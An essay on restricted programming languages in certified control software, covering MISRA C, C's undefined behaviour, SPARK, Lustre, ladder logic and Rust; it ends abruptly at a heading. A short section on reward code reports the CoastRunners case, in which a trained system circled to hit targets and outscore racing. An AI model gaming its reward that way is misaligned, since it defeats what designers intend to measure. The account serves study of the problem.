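# Restricted programming languages in certified control software, and what they offer reward code for learning systems

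## Why safety-critical control software is written in restricted languages

Control software senses a machine's state and drives the machine. An anti-lock brake controller, a flight control computer and a railway interlocking (the system that keeps two trains from receiving conflicting routes) all run a loop that reads the sensors, computes a response and commands the actuators. Each pass has to finish on time, sometimes within a few milliseconds, and the loop may run for months without a restart. Usually nobody is on hand to deal with a crash or an error message, and a calculation error can make a brake or rudder move incorrectly.

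Safety-critical control software normally needs approval from someone other than its developers. For airliners, this is an aviation authority. European railway projects use an independent assessor, and carmakers mostly rely on assessors from outside the project, who may work for the same company. Here, *certifier* means any of these. Certifying control software means using requirements, tests, reviews and analyses to satisfy the certifier that the software is fit for its task.

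For most software, nobody can give a certifier a proof that it has no faults. CENELEC's *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023), the European standard for railway software, states that there is no known way to prove a safety-related program of any real complexity free of faults, especially faults of specification and design. The standards therefore assign software an *integrity level* based on the harm its failure could do, and prescribe more demanding methods at higher levels.

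| Field | Standard | Edition in force, December 2026 | Integrity levels, least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | DO-178C | 2011 | Design assurance level (DAL) E to A |
| Railways | EN 50716 | 2023 | Basic Integrity, then safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4 |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D |
| Industry in general | IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | SIL 1 to 4 |

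Two of the standards in these rows are changing. CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011* (2011), the railway standard that most of the literature still cites, went out of force on 30 October 2026. EN 50716 replaces both it and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. IEC (2026) closed the vote on the third edition of IEC 61508's software part on 13 November 2026 but still lists the text as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

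### What the standards require of a language

None of the four standards prescribes a particular programming language. DO-178C requires developers to write their own code standards. These code standards must name the language and any *language subset*, meaning the language with some features forbidden. They must also cite an unambiguous definition of the language's syntax, control behaviour, data behaviour and side effects, which may require excluding some features. ISO 26262 highly recommends language subsets at all four ASILs. IEC 61508 highly recommends a strongly typed language at every SIL, and a subset at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

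The railway standard EN 50128 rated languages by name, but its successor, EN 50716, lists seven properties that a suitable language has. The language should have documented and defined operational semantics, meaning an exact account of what the machine will execute for every element of the language. It should have a strong type system, support modular design and allow comments. It should also support testing, the measurement of test coverage, and *static analysis*, the examination of a program with a tool without running it. CENELEC highly recommends all seven from SIL 1 upwards and makes the defined semantics mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A project that departs from a highly recommended technique must record its reasons.

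The standard's guidance also discourages language features such as dynamic memory allocation, unconditional jumps and recursion, and it singles out pointers in C as error-prone. Projects are expected to analyse their chosen language for such weaknesses and compensate for them with a coding standard, which is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, say that safety standards across industries all mandate or recommend subsetting. This summary is fair, but largely because it includes "recommend". The current IEC 61508 makes no recommendation for or against subsets at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the technique tables of EN 50716 no longer list them separately. In rail, the restriction now comes through the coding standard.

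### What the C standard leaves open

C is the most widely used language for embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment. It has compilers for almost any processor, produces fast code whose resource use a programmer can roughly predict, and gives direct access to hardware. Bagnara and colleagues trace its weaknesses to the same qualities. The C standard leaves hundreds of behaviours not fully defined so that every compiler can use whatever its processor does fastest. These behaviours fall into three classes, apart from some matters of local convention, such as character sets.

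- *Undefined behaviour* is an operation for which the standard imposes no requirement, so the compiled program may do anything. Reading a local variable before giving it a value is an example.
- *Unspecified behaviour* leaves the compiler two or more possibilities without fixing which one it takes. If a function call has two arguments and each reads a sensor, C does not settle which sensor the program reads first.
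- *Implementation-defined behaviour* is a choice that each compiler makes and has to document, such as the size of an ordinary integer. Bagnara, Barr and Hill (2020), in *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012*, count 112 of these in the 1999 version of C and remark that most programmers do not know most of them.

Undefined behaviour is the most troublesome, and a two-line program is enough to show it:

```c
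uint32_t i = 1;
i = i << 32;
```

The second line shifts a 32-bit integer left by 32 places. The C standard leaves any shift by the integer's full width or more undefined. Intel processors since the 286 use only the five lowest bits of the shift count, which limits how long the instruction can take. Those bits are all zero in 32, which is 100000 in binary, so the processor shifts by zero places and `i` is still 1. On a 32-bit ARM processor, common in embedded work, the same shift gives 0, the result one would expect from moving the single 1 off the left-hand end and filling the space with zeros.

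Suppose a controller has `n` sensors and keeps one bit for each sensor it must monitor. A common way to set these bits is to shift 1 left by `n` places and subtract 1. With three sensors, 1 becomes 8, and 8 − 1 = 7, or 111 in binary. With 32 sensors, the programmer expects the shift to give 0, and subtracting 1 from an unsigned 0 wraps around to 32 ones, which is correct. But if the shift leaves the 1 unchanged, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and the controller monitors no sensors. Every test with 31 or fewer sensors passes, and every test on the ARM board may pass too.

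The C committee could define the result of an oversized shift as 0, but processors that mask the shift count would then need extra instructions, and C's users chose the language partly to avoid hidden overhead of that kind. Compilers also rely on undefined behaviour to optimise code. Because signed integer overflow is undefined, a compiler may assume it never happens and delete a test such as `if (x + 1 < x)`, which a careful programmer might write to catch it.

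*A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) concludes that a program with undefined behaviour has no defined meaning. A test of such a program shows only what happened in one run, with one compiler and one set of options, and a reviewer cannot determine from the source code what the machine will do. The authors' company, BUGSENG, sells tools that check C code against coding rules, and Roberto Bagnara sits on the working group that writes the best-known set, but anyone can check this claim against the C standard. Read literally, the criterion that EN 50716 makes mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4 also rules out full C, because nobody can say exactly what every element of the language will execute. A project that wants to use C at those levels has to forbid the undefined operations and specify the compiler's documented choices itself.

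### Questions that no tool can always answer

Even if a language had no undefined behaviour, a certifier would still want to know whether a program could ever divide by zero, and no tool can determine that correctly for every program.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. It follows that no perfect checker for division by zero can exist. Suppose we add a line that divides by zero to the end of a program that contains no division. The new program divides by zero exactly when the original reaches its end, so a perfect checker would reveal whether the original stops. Questions that no algorithm can answer for every program are called *undecidable*. Bagnara and colleagues put buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), memory leaks and most other properties worth checking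 in the same class.

A real controller has finite memory, so in principle a tool could go through all its possible states. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is too many to go through in practice.

Any tool that examines such a property needs a third verdict besides yes and no, namely "don't know". Bagnara and colleagues describe three ways a tool can handle these doubtful places. It can leave them out of its report and possibly miss real violations, report them as violations and raise false alarms, or mark them separately as cautions. A *sound* analysis never misses a violation of the property it checks, though it may raise false alarms, so a tool that leaves out the doubtful places is not sound. Soundness is valuable to a certifier because when a sound tool reports nothing, that is evidence that the code doesn't violate the property. It also makes more work for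 the developers, since somebody has to look into every alarm.

Forbidding features helps in two ways. First, it can replace a hard question with a stricter rule that is easier to check. Whether a program ever reads a variable before setting it depends on which paths the program takes when it runs, and is undecidable. A restricted language can instead require every variable to get a value on the line that declares it. This is a *decidable rule*, meaning that an algorithm can in principle always determine whether a program complies, because compliance depends only on the program's text. A program that obeys the rule cannot read a variable before setting it, but the rule also rejects some correct programs, such as one that declares a variable and sets it two lines later.

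Restricted languages make programs easier to check by removing features that make checking hard. One such feature is recursion, where a function calls itself. Each active function call uses memory from a region called the stack, and a controller fails if it runs out of stack. With recursion, the depth of calls can depend on the data, so the maximum stack use is hard to determine. If the language forbids recursion, along with calls whose target the checking tool cannot identify, the calls form a finite diagram with no cycles, and the worst case is the path that uses the most memory. For example, suppose the main program needs 100 bytes and calls A, which needs 200, and B, which needs 50. If B calls C, which needs 300, the worst case is 100 + 50 + 300 = 450 bytes, whatever the sensor readings are. Similarly, a fixed limit on the number of times each loop can repeat makes it easier to determine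 the longest running time.

Language restrictions help analysis tools even when a question is undecidable. Bagnara and colleagues point out that limits on pointer conversions and backward jumps make a program easier for a tool to track, so the tool can run faster and return fewer "don't know" answers.

### Three ways to restrict a language

The mildest approach keeps the language and its compilers but forbids dangerous constructs by rule. MISRA C, a set of coding guidelines that began in the British motor industry, takes this approach. Engineers can adopt it without retraining and can apply it, with some difficulty, to existing code. But some of its rules are undecidable, and developers may break most of the rules if they record a justification.

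SPARK Ada's designers went further, removing features from Ada, a language with stricter types than C, until mathematical proof became practical. Programmers attach *contracts* to pieces of code, stating what must be true before each piece runs, what will be true afterwards, and which data it reads and writes. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies its contracts and that no *run-time error*, such as an overflow or a division by zero, can occur.

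Lustre, and the industrial tool SCADE that grew out of it, drop the general-purpose language altogether. An engineer writes equations between *streams*, which are infinite sequences of the values a variable takes at each step, and a compiler turns the equations into C. Lustre cannot express some computations, but this restriction guarantees certain properties for every program the compiler accepts. For example, every accepted program finishes each step in bounded time, so engineers don't need to analyse this for individual programs.

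### Fixed, limited and full variability

Factory and plant engineering developed the idea of a deliberately restricted language independently, and its standards have terms for it. IEC 61511 is the version of IEC 61508 for process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas, where safety systems typically shut a plant down when a pressure or temperature goes out of range. The standard classifies languages by how much freedom they give the user.

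With a *fixed programming language*, users can only set parameters, such as the pressure at which a transmitter raises an alarm. A *limited variability language*, as exida's *Limited variability language (LVL)* defines it, lets users combine ready-made library functions suited to their application. A *full variability language* has no such limits. Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?* gives C, C++, Java and Pascal as examples. In PLCnext Engineer, a programming tool for industrial controllers, the full form of Structured Text, a Pascal-like language made for such controllers, also counts as a full variability language.

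Ladder logic is the standard example of limited variability. Before factories had programmable controllers they ran on relays, switches that an electric current opens and closes, and electricians drew relay circuits as ladders with one circuit to a rung. Ladder logic keeps the drawing and replaces the relays with software. Contacts side by side along a rung mean AND, and contacts on parallel branches mean OR. A rung that controls a motor might amount to this:

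```
motor = (start OR motor) AND NOT stop AND guard_closed
```

The motor runs if the safety guard is closed, nobody is pressing stop, and either someone is pressing start or the motor was already running. On every pass the controller reads its inputs, works through the rungs from top to bottom and sets its outputs. If the dialect has no backward jumps, the number and content of the rungs limit how long a pass can take. The program has no pointers to corrupt, and an electrician who doesn't know C can check the logic.

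The choice of language determines which standard applies. The amended text of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2017), which IEC still sells as current (IEC, 2026), covers application programs written in fixed and limited variability languages. Developers who want to use a full variability language must follow the software part of IEC 61508, which has a longer list of methods. The help pages of PLCnext Engineer explain that limited languages are preferred because complex code is prone to errors. This rationale is hard to dispute, but it comes from a vendor and is not a measurement.

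If the engineer leaves `guard_closed` off the rung, no ladder editor will report an error. The program is still simple, bounded and easy to read, but it lets the motor start with the guard open.

### Reward code, policies and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a program that scores behaviour instead of writing the rule that picks the actions, so the difficulty moves to the scoring program. A training procedure adjusts the system over very many trials so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The learned rule or network that chooses the actions is the *policy*, and the program that computes the score is the *reward code*. Reward code includes the automatic graders that mark a language model's answers, for instance by running tests on code the model has written.

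Railway engineers are wary of letting a learned policy control anything important. CENELEC lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" in the architecture of software at SIL 1 to SIL 4, so a project needs a written rationale to use them. CENELEC's draft amendment, *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), is intended to clarify this provision without changing its substance. Reward code raises fewer difficulties of principle, because much of it is ordinary software that repeatedly reads some state and computes a number. Engineers can write that software in a restricted language.

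*Reward hacking* is gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a much-cited case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players see the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The system steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the system scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

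Nothing in that account points to a programming error. The score went up when the boat hit a target, as the game's designers intended, and the mistake was using that score to measure racing. No coding rule or proof of freedom from run-time errors would have caught it. Other reward hacks do begin with an ordinary fault in the code. Restrictions can help with those, and may matter more there than in a brake controller. A sensor reading that triggers a bad shift occurs by chance, perhaps once in years of driving, whereas training makes any behaviour more frequent if a faulty calculation scores it highly.

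## How MISRA C defines a safer subset by rules

MISRA C is a list of 223 guidelines for writing C in systems where a software failure could injure people. MISRA, originally short for Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, is now a not-for-profit consortium of manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics.

The MISRA project began in 1990 as part of a British government programme (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018, *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role*). In November 1994 it published guidelines for vehicle software that advised developers to consider a restricted subset of a programming language. Ford and Land Rover were each writing in-house rules for C at the time. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, they agreed that a joint publication would benefit the industry more, and seven main authors from five member organisations wrote the first edition of MISRA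 C, published in 1998.

Other industries soon adopted MISRA C. According to MISRA, the 2004 edition split compound rules so that each covers one issue, and removed the option of checking code without a tool. The 2012 edition, published in March 2013, gave better reasons for each guideline and marked which rules are decidable. The 2023 edition added support for newer versions of C, and the 2025 edition replaced all the earlier ones.

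The list grew from 159 guidelines in 2013 to 175 in 2020. Perforce's *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025) counts 221 in the 2023 edition. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) reports four additions and two deletions since then, which makes 223, and SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists the same total. Perforce gives 225 for the new edition, apparently without subtracting the deletions.

### How MISRA classifies the guidelines

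*MISRA Compliance:2020* (MISRA, 2020) sets out the process a project must follow before it can call its code "MISRA compliant". The process distinguishes two kinds of guideline, rules and directives. A *rule* depends only on the source code, so a tool can check it, within the limits of decidability. A *directive* also refers to requirements, design documents or working methods, or leaves something to judgement. "Run-time failures shall be minimized" is a directive because no one can tell from the code alone how much a team should have done to prevent failures. In 2020, 158 of the 175 guidelines were rules.

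Each guideline also belongs to a category, which determines what happens when code breaks it:

- *Mandatory*: compliant code never breaks the guideline. SciTools lists 22 of these in the 2025 edition.
- *Required*: code may break the guideline only under a *deviation*, a recorded and justified exception. There are 154.
- *Advisory*: the team follows the guideline as far as is practical. It has to identify violations but does not have to justify each one formally. There are 47.

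A project can move a guideline to a stricter category but cannot relax one. The only exception is that it may *disapply* an advisory guideline, leaving it unchecked, if it records why.

MISRA also labels each rule by how much code a tool must examine to check it. Some rules apply to a single translation unit, which is one source file and the header files it includes. For example, a tool can check file by file that every `switch` statement has a default case. Other rules apply to the whole system, such as the rule that a name shared between files must have exactly one definition, and a tool needs all the files to check them. Two components that each comply can therefore break a rule when a project combines them, and a customer who receives a component only as compiled code cannot check the system-wide rules properly.

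The last label marks a rule as decidable or undecidable. A rule is generally undecidable if it depends on a variable's value at run time or on whether execution reaches a certain line. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) counts 37 undecidable rules among the 158. Eleven of the 37 are mandatory, so nobody may break them, but no tool can fully check them.

A checking tool can deal with a "don't know" in the three ways described earlier, or it can mix the first two:

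| What the tool does | Can it miss violations? | Can it raise false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | Yes | No |
| Reports a violation | No | Yes |
| Reports some doubtful cases and drops others | Yes | Yes |
| Reports a separate caution | No | Yes, but only among the cautions |

Bagnara and colleagues regard tools that miss violations as unsuitable for safety-related development. When a tool reports a possible violation, MISRA's process requires the team either to change the code until the message goes away or to record why the code complies. A qualified technical authority reviews that record.

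### Recursion

Rule 17.2 reads: "Functions shall not call themselves, either directly or indirectly." It is a required rule, and it keeps the use of stack memory predictable. Checking it looks easy until the program contains something like this:

```c
void (*on_fault)(void);

void check_brakes(void)
{
    if (pressure_is_low()) {
        on_fault();
    }
}
```

`on_fault` is a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of a function. The last call runs whichever function the program most recently stored there. If another file stores `check_brakes` itself, or a function that calls `check_brakes`, the program is recursive. To detect this, a tool has to work out every value the pointer could hold at that call, which is undecidable.

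A cruder check always gives an answer. The tool draws an arrow from each function to every function it calls by name, looks for loops in the diagram, and flags every call through a pointer as doubtful. Bagnara and colleagues point out that this check raises no false alarms if the program has no function pointers. The one exception is a recursive call on a line that can never execute, which Rule 17.2 permits but the check flags. Another MISRA rule forbids unreachable code, so the programmer should remove that line anyway.

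Programs that use callbacks need function pointers. For these, Bagnara and colleagues suggest restricting pointers by type. A tool could, for instance, assume that a call through a pointer may reach any function that has matching parameters and whose address the program stores, and add an arrow to the diagram for each one. The tool would reject some harmless programs, but it would never miss a loop in the diagram.

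### Reading a variable before setting it

Rule 9.1 is mandatory. It forbids reading an ordinary local variable before the program has given it a value, which is undefined behaviour. The following code chooses a limit on brake pressure:

```c
uint16_t limit;

if (mode == DRY) {
    limit = 900U;
} else if (mode == WET) {
    limit = 600U;
}
apply_brakes(limit);
```

If code in another file ensures that `mode` is always `DRY` or `WET`, the program obeys Rule 9.1. A tool can prove this if it can track `mode` through the whole system.

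Bagnara and colleagues argue that the tool's ability to follow assignments through nested loops and branches works against the purpose of the rule here. A person can't follow them, yet a reviewer still has to confirm that `limit` gets the *correct* value in every case, and may have to do so again six months later when someone changes the code. They say the code is not good enough if checking one variable takes a reviewer more than 30 seconds or a minute. This is a sensible rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

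They recommend a check that Java compilers use, called *definite assignment*. The compiler looks only at the paths visible in the text and requires each one to set the variable before the program reads it. It would reject the code above because the text contains a path on which `mode` is neither `DRY` nor `WET`. Once the programmer adds a final `else` that sets a cautious limit, a reviewer can check the result at a glance.

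Their 2022 paper also mentions the simpler rule from the previous section, under which every variable gets a value on the line that declares it. Recent versions of the compilers GCC and Clang can do this automatically with at most a negligible slowdown. This removes the undefined behaviour but can hide a mistake. If the programmer writes `uint16_t limit = 0U;` and a colleague later adds a `SNOW` mode without setting its limit, the car will brake with a limit of zero in snow, and no checker for Rule 9.1 will report the missing case, which definite assignment would have caught.

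### What a deviation must establish

Rule 11.4 forbids conversions between integers and pointers to data. A converted integer may not be a valid address, may lose digits if the pointer type is narrower, or may point to a location where the processor cannot read a value of that size. But controllers constantly need to do this, because hardware devices appear to the processor as fixed memory addresses:

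```c
#define BRAKE_VALVE ((volatile uint32_t *)0x40021000U)
```

This line is correct if a valve register really is at that address. Bagnara and colleagues read a guideline as a warning that a construct is dangerous. On their reading, a programmer may use the construct only if it is needed and safe, and if a colleague can quickly be convinced of both. The valve code needs it because standard C has no better way to name a hardware address. The safety argument is that the chip's manual gives this address for a 32-bit register, and that the address is a multiple of four, as the processor requires. To make the argument easy to check, the team can put all such addresses in one header file, where a reviewer can compare them with the manual line by line.

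SciTools lists Rule 11.4 as advisory, although the rule uses "shall", MISRA's usual term for stricter rules. If the rule is advisory, a project only has to identify the conversion, unless the project has chosen to treat the rule more strictly. Violating a required rule calls for a full deviation record. MISRA wants the record to name the guideline, describe when the violation is acceptable, give the reason for it, explain the language issues and state the precautions. A reviewer must also be able to find every place in the code where the deviation applies.

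MISRA accepts a rule violation only if it improves overall code quality without harming safety, gives access to hardware, or is unavoidable when the project brings in code from elsewhere. It doesn't accept violations made for the developer's convenience or ones that a reasonable alternative would avoid.

*MISRA Compliance:2020* includes a complete sample record for an imaginary vehicle project that multiplies two unsigned 16-bit numbers to get a 32-bit result. To satisfy Rule 10.6, the programmers explicitly convert both numbers to 32 bits before multiplying. Their compiler then calls a library routine that takes up to 100 clock cycles, although the processor has an instruction that can do the multiplication in one cycle. At 25 MHz the routine takes up to 4 microseconds, and the design requires the result within 10. If the programmers leave out the conversions, the compiler uses the single-cycle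 instruction.

The team records why it cannot raise the clock speed, replace the processor (which would cost about $250,000), change compilers or rewrite the library routine. It limits the deviation to this one form of multiplication and suppresses the checker's warnings only there. A team leader proposes the deviation and the engineering director approves it.

The specimen is thorough, but it wrongly states that C gives the same result with or without the explicit conversions and that the deviation has no consequences. With 32-bit integers, C converts unsigned 16-bit numbers to *signed* 32-bit ones before multiplying them. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, but 65,535 × 65,535 is 4,294,836,225, so large inputs cause a signed overflow that the explicit conversions would have prevented. The fast instruction would probably still produce the right bits, but the compiler may delete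 a later check because signed overflow is undefined. The deviation would be sound if the team had shown that the product stays below the limit, but the record doesn't require this.

Such a mistake can spread through *deviation permits*, which are approved descriptions of common cases. MISRA lets projects write them to save work, since many records can cite the same permit. The permit cited in the specimen has the same gap. In the same document, MISRA warns that the protection one guideline gives may depend on another, so a deviation can have unintended effects.

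### Error prevention and bug finding

The valve address breaks a rule without being a bug. Such violations are common under MISRA C, which is one reason Bagnara and colleagues call the guidelines a strategy of error prevention that has little in common with bug finding. A bug finder searches finished code for actual mistakes. Its users can tolerate missed bugs but soon stop reading its reports if many are false alarms, so the developers of the Clang Static Analyzer, a free bug finder for C, do all they can to avoid them. When checking MISRA compliance, false alarms are a nuisance, but missed violations are worse, because if the tool can miss any, somebody has to look for them by other means. Finding every cause of run-time errors in a program does not show that it complies.

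Bagnara and colleagues count 40 guidelines (36 rules and 4 directives), out of the 173 in force in 2018, that depend on the program's semantics, meaning what it does when it runs. They include most of the guidelines that bear directly on crashes, such as those on run-time failures, pointers outside an array and oversized shifts. A tool vendor can cover most of the other 133 with much simpler analysis. SciTools reports that its tool supports 207 of the 223 current guidelines, but a certifier can't tell from that figure how often the tool misses violations of the guidelines that depend on semantics.

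Rule 2.2, a required rule, is so broad that nobody can show compliance with it. It forbids dead code, which MISRA defines as any operation that runs but could be removed without changing what the program does. For example, a loop might send the eight bits of a byte and shift a mask one place after each bit. The shift after the eighth bit has no effect, so it counts as dead code, but removing it would make the loop worse. To prove that a program has no dead code, one would have to consider every combination of operations and show that removing it changes the program's behaviour for some input. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that teams will either claim compliance they cannot demonstrate or write a deviation saying that they did their best. They proposed replacing the rule with a directive to minimise unjustified dead code. SciTools' list for 2025 still includes the rule as required.

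### The Power of Ten

Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) thought that long rule lists had little effect on how people write code. In *The Power of 10: Rules for Developing Safety-Critical Code* (2006) he proposed ten rules, few enough to remember and strict enough for tools to check:

1. Use simple control flow, with no `goto` and no recursion.
2. Give every loop a fixed upper limit that a tool can easily prove.
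3. Allocate no memory after the program has started up.
4. Keep each function short enough to print on one page, or about 60 lines.
5. Include at least two assertions per function on average. An assertion is a check that something which should always be true is true.
6. Declare data in the smallest possible scope.
7. Check the value that each function returns and the parameters that it receives.
8. Use the preprocessor, which edits the text of a C program before compilation, only for header files and simple macros.
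9. Follow at most one pointer at a time, and use no function pointers.
10. Compile with all warnings on from the first day, run a static analyser daily, and leave no warnings.

Several of Holzmann's rules are stricter than their MISRA counterparts. Because he forbids function pointers, a tool can check his recursion ban by looking for cycles in the call graph. His limit on loops also goes further than MISRA's rules, which push `for` loops towards a known number of repetitions but, according to Bagnara and colleagues, do not completely achieve it. MISRA is stricter on memory, since Rule 21.3 forbids C's standard allocation functions even at start-up.

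Holzmann's ten rules do not cover everything that the C standard leaves open, such as oversized shifts and the order in which C evaluates expressions. Holzmann leaves such problems to compiler warnings and the static analyser, so a team's protection depends on the quality of those tools. MISRA C addresses both problems explicitly, but few programmers will know its longer list of rules by heart. JPL later adopted a longer standard for C, which MISRA C strongly influenced.

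### What changed in 2025

LDRA, whose employee Andrew Banks chairs the MISRA C working group, counts 79 changed guidelines in MISRA C:2025, but most of the changes only clarify the text. Two of the four new rules concern where a program may declare variables that several files share, and another requires programmers to write out comparisons between a pointer and the null pointer. The fourth, Rule 19.3, concerns unions, pieces of memory that a program can treat as one of several types. A program may now read a union only as a type it has already written there. According to Perforce, the pointer rules, including 11.4, now take account of `intptr_t`, an integer type large enough to hold an address, which gives low-level code more freedom to treat addresses as numbers.

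MISRA also disapplied Rule 15.5, which advised giving each function only one exit, at its end. Qt's *MISRA C:2025* cautions that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage a similar practice, so some projects will have to keep the rule.

Alongside the new edition, MISRA (2025) defended C against critics who argue that it is unsuitable for critical software because programs can so easily corrupt their own memory. As evidence, MISRA matched its guidelines to 42 entries on memory safety in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It found that the guidelines cover all 42 at least partly, and it rated the coverage of 37 as strong.

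This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a "strong" rating means that at least one specific rule addresses the weakness, not that a tool can always detect it. The main rule against writing outside a block of memory, 18.1, is undecidable. Integer overflow and null pointer use get only a weak rating. For both, MISRA cites its directive to minimise run-time failures, which doesn't specify how to do so.

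### Code written by AI models

*MISRA Compliance:2020* divides code into *native code*, which a project develops itself and writes to comply with the guidelines, and *adopted code*, which comes from outside. The document does not mention AI, but if engineers have an AI model write a function for their own project, the function fits the definition of native code. All the guidelines that the project applies to its own code then apply to the function, and the team needs the same tool checks and deviation records as for code written by a person.

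MISRA counts automatically generated code as adopted code, which a project may hold to a looser set of categories, but the generators it gives as examples are tools that translate a design model into C. A team can study how such a translator works and justify the patterns in its output once, and MISRA publishes deviation permits and a separate family of documents for this kind of generator. An AI model may produce different code each time for the same request, so a justification for one piece of its output is little help in justifying the next. Whatever the source of the code, someone in the project has to approve each deviation and must understand the code well enough to judge it.

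### Rust as an alternative to rules

Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level work as C, and its compiler enforces some of what MISRA C requires. Rust Blog's *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (2026) reports on interviews with engineers, one of whom estimated that the compiler does roughly 90% of the checks for which their own team had needed external tools. MISRA's addendum to the 2025 edition of MISRA C examines, guideline by guideline, how the standard applies to Rust.

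The compiler's help varies a good deal from rule to rule:

| MISRA C rule | What happens in Rust |
|---|---|
| 9.1, no reading before setting | The compiler rejects the program, using a check much like definite assignment |
| 17.2, no recursion | The compiler accepts recursion |
| 11.4, no conversion between integers and pointers | The compiler accepts the conversion, but using the pointer requires a block marked `unsafe` |
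| 18.1, no pointers outside an array | Ordinary array accesses include a check at run time, which stops the program if the index is out of range |
| 12.2, no oversized shifts | The result is defined, but depends on the compiler's settings |

Teams that need to certify Rust software still want coding rules. The draft *Safety-Critical Rust Coding Guidelines* (Coding Guidelines Subcommittee, 2025) ban recursion and match that rule to MISRA C.

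An `unsafe` block somewhat resembles a MISRA deviation. It marks a place where the programmer takes responsibility for something the compiler cannot check, and a reviewer can find every such place with a text search. But an `unsafe` block compiles without a stated reason or an approval, both of which MISRA requires for a deviation.

Rust also does not fix the error in the previous section's controller, which works out which of its 32 sensors to monitor by shifting 1 left by 32 places. If the team compiles with overflow checks, the shift stops the program. Optimised builds leave these checks out by default, and Rust then masks the shift count as Intel processors do, so the controller again monitors no sensors. Because Rust removes the undefined behaviour, the result is the same on every processor, but it is still wrong. Rule 12.2 of MISRA C forbids the shift, but the rule is undecidable, so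 a tool may only be able to report that the code might break it.

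## Whether following MISRA C reduces faults

Supporters of MISRA C expect programmers who follow its rules to make fewer mistakes and to produce code that is easier to analyse with tools. The best-known measurements of the first benefit are unfavourable, but they come from code that was not written to follow the rules. The evidence for easier analysis is stronger, and much of it comes from flight-control software for Airbus airliners.

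### How correcting violations can add faults

In *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, Hatton (2005) argued that a team that corrects every MISRA violation may end up with more faults than it had before, because any edit to a program can introduce a fault. Hatton supported restricting C. He had written a book on safer subsets ten years earlier and had just proposed a compact rule set of his own, based on constructs that measurements had linked to failures.

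Suppose that a checker flags f genuine faults and g harmless constructs in every 1,000 lines, and that each correction adds a new fault with probability p. A team that corrects everything removes the f old faults and adds (f + g)p new ones on average, so the program gets worse if

(f + g)p > f

Hatton set the number of genuine faults, f, at 8, the average for commercial C in his earlier work. He took the probability that a correction introduces a new fault, p = 0.15, from E. N. Adams's 1984 study of fault repairs at IBM. For the 2004 edition of MISRA C, he estimated 35 false alarms for every genuine fault, or g = 280 false alarms in total. Correcting everything flagged would then remove 8 faults and introduce (8 + 280) × 0.15 = 43.2 new ones. To break even, p would have to be 8/288, or about 0.028. For the 1998 edition, with 50 false alarms per genuine fault, the break-even value was about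 0.02.

The ratios come from seven commercial packages with about 135,000 lines in total. They included an engine management system, a racing car controller, a satellite communication system and a JavaScript interpreter. Hatton used two checking tools, which could check only about 80% of the rules in each edition because some rules were ambiguous. MISRA intended the 2004 revision to reduce false alarms, and it reduced them by 29%. But much the same rules still produced the most false alarms, including those on pointer conversions, missing braces and bitwise operations on signed integers. The new edition even prohibited `float32 = 1.5;`, because in C the constant 1.5 has a wider type than the variable, although the conversion loses no precision.

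The figure of 8 faults did not come from these seven packages. Hatton assumed, in MISRA's favor, that the rules catch all the faults expected in such code, and he counted every other violation as a false alarm. He reports no check of individual violations, so the ratio is an estimate.

The value of p is a bigger problem, because Adams studied repairs of real faults, where a programmer has to change what the program does, whereas many MISRA corrections don't change its behaviour. Three of the eight noisiest rules in the 1998 edition call for braces, parentheses or a suffix on a constant. After adding braces, a team can compile the old and new versions and confirm that the machine instructions are identical.

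A small edit can still introduce a fault. Suppose a heater should come on if `temperature < 10`, and a programmer changes the condition to `temperature < 10U`. The `U` makes the constant unsigned. If `temperature` is a 32-bit signed integer, C now converts it to unsigned too, so −5 becomes 4,294,967,291 and the heater stays off. MISRA's conversion rules should flag the new line if someone runs the checker again.

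It is therefore better to give the two kinds of correction separate probabilities. If real repairs keep Adams's 0.15 and a correction of harmless code adds a fault with probability q, compliance makes the program worse when 8 × 0.15 + 280q > 8, which means q is above about 0.024, or one new fault in 41 edits. Adams's figure is little help in estimating q. It is probably far below 0.024 for changes to braces and parentheses, but it may not be for changes to pointer and integer conversions.

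The calculation also applies only to existing code, since a programmer who writes the braces in the first place has nothing to correct. For new code, Hatton objected instead that having to comply distracts programmers from more important matters, such as whether the algorithm is right, but he gave no measurements of this. He limited his conclusion to full, literal compliance and accepted that careful use of deviations could recover some value.

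### Two projects at NXP

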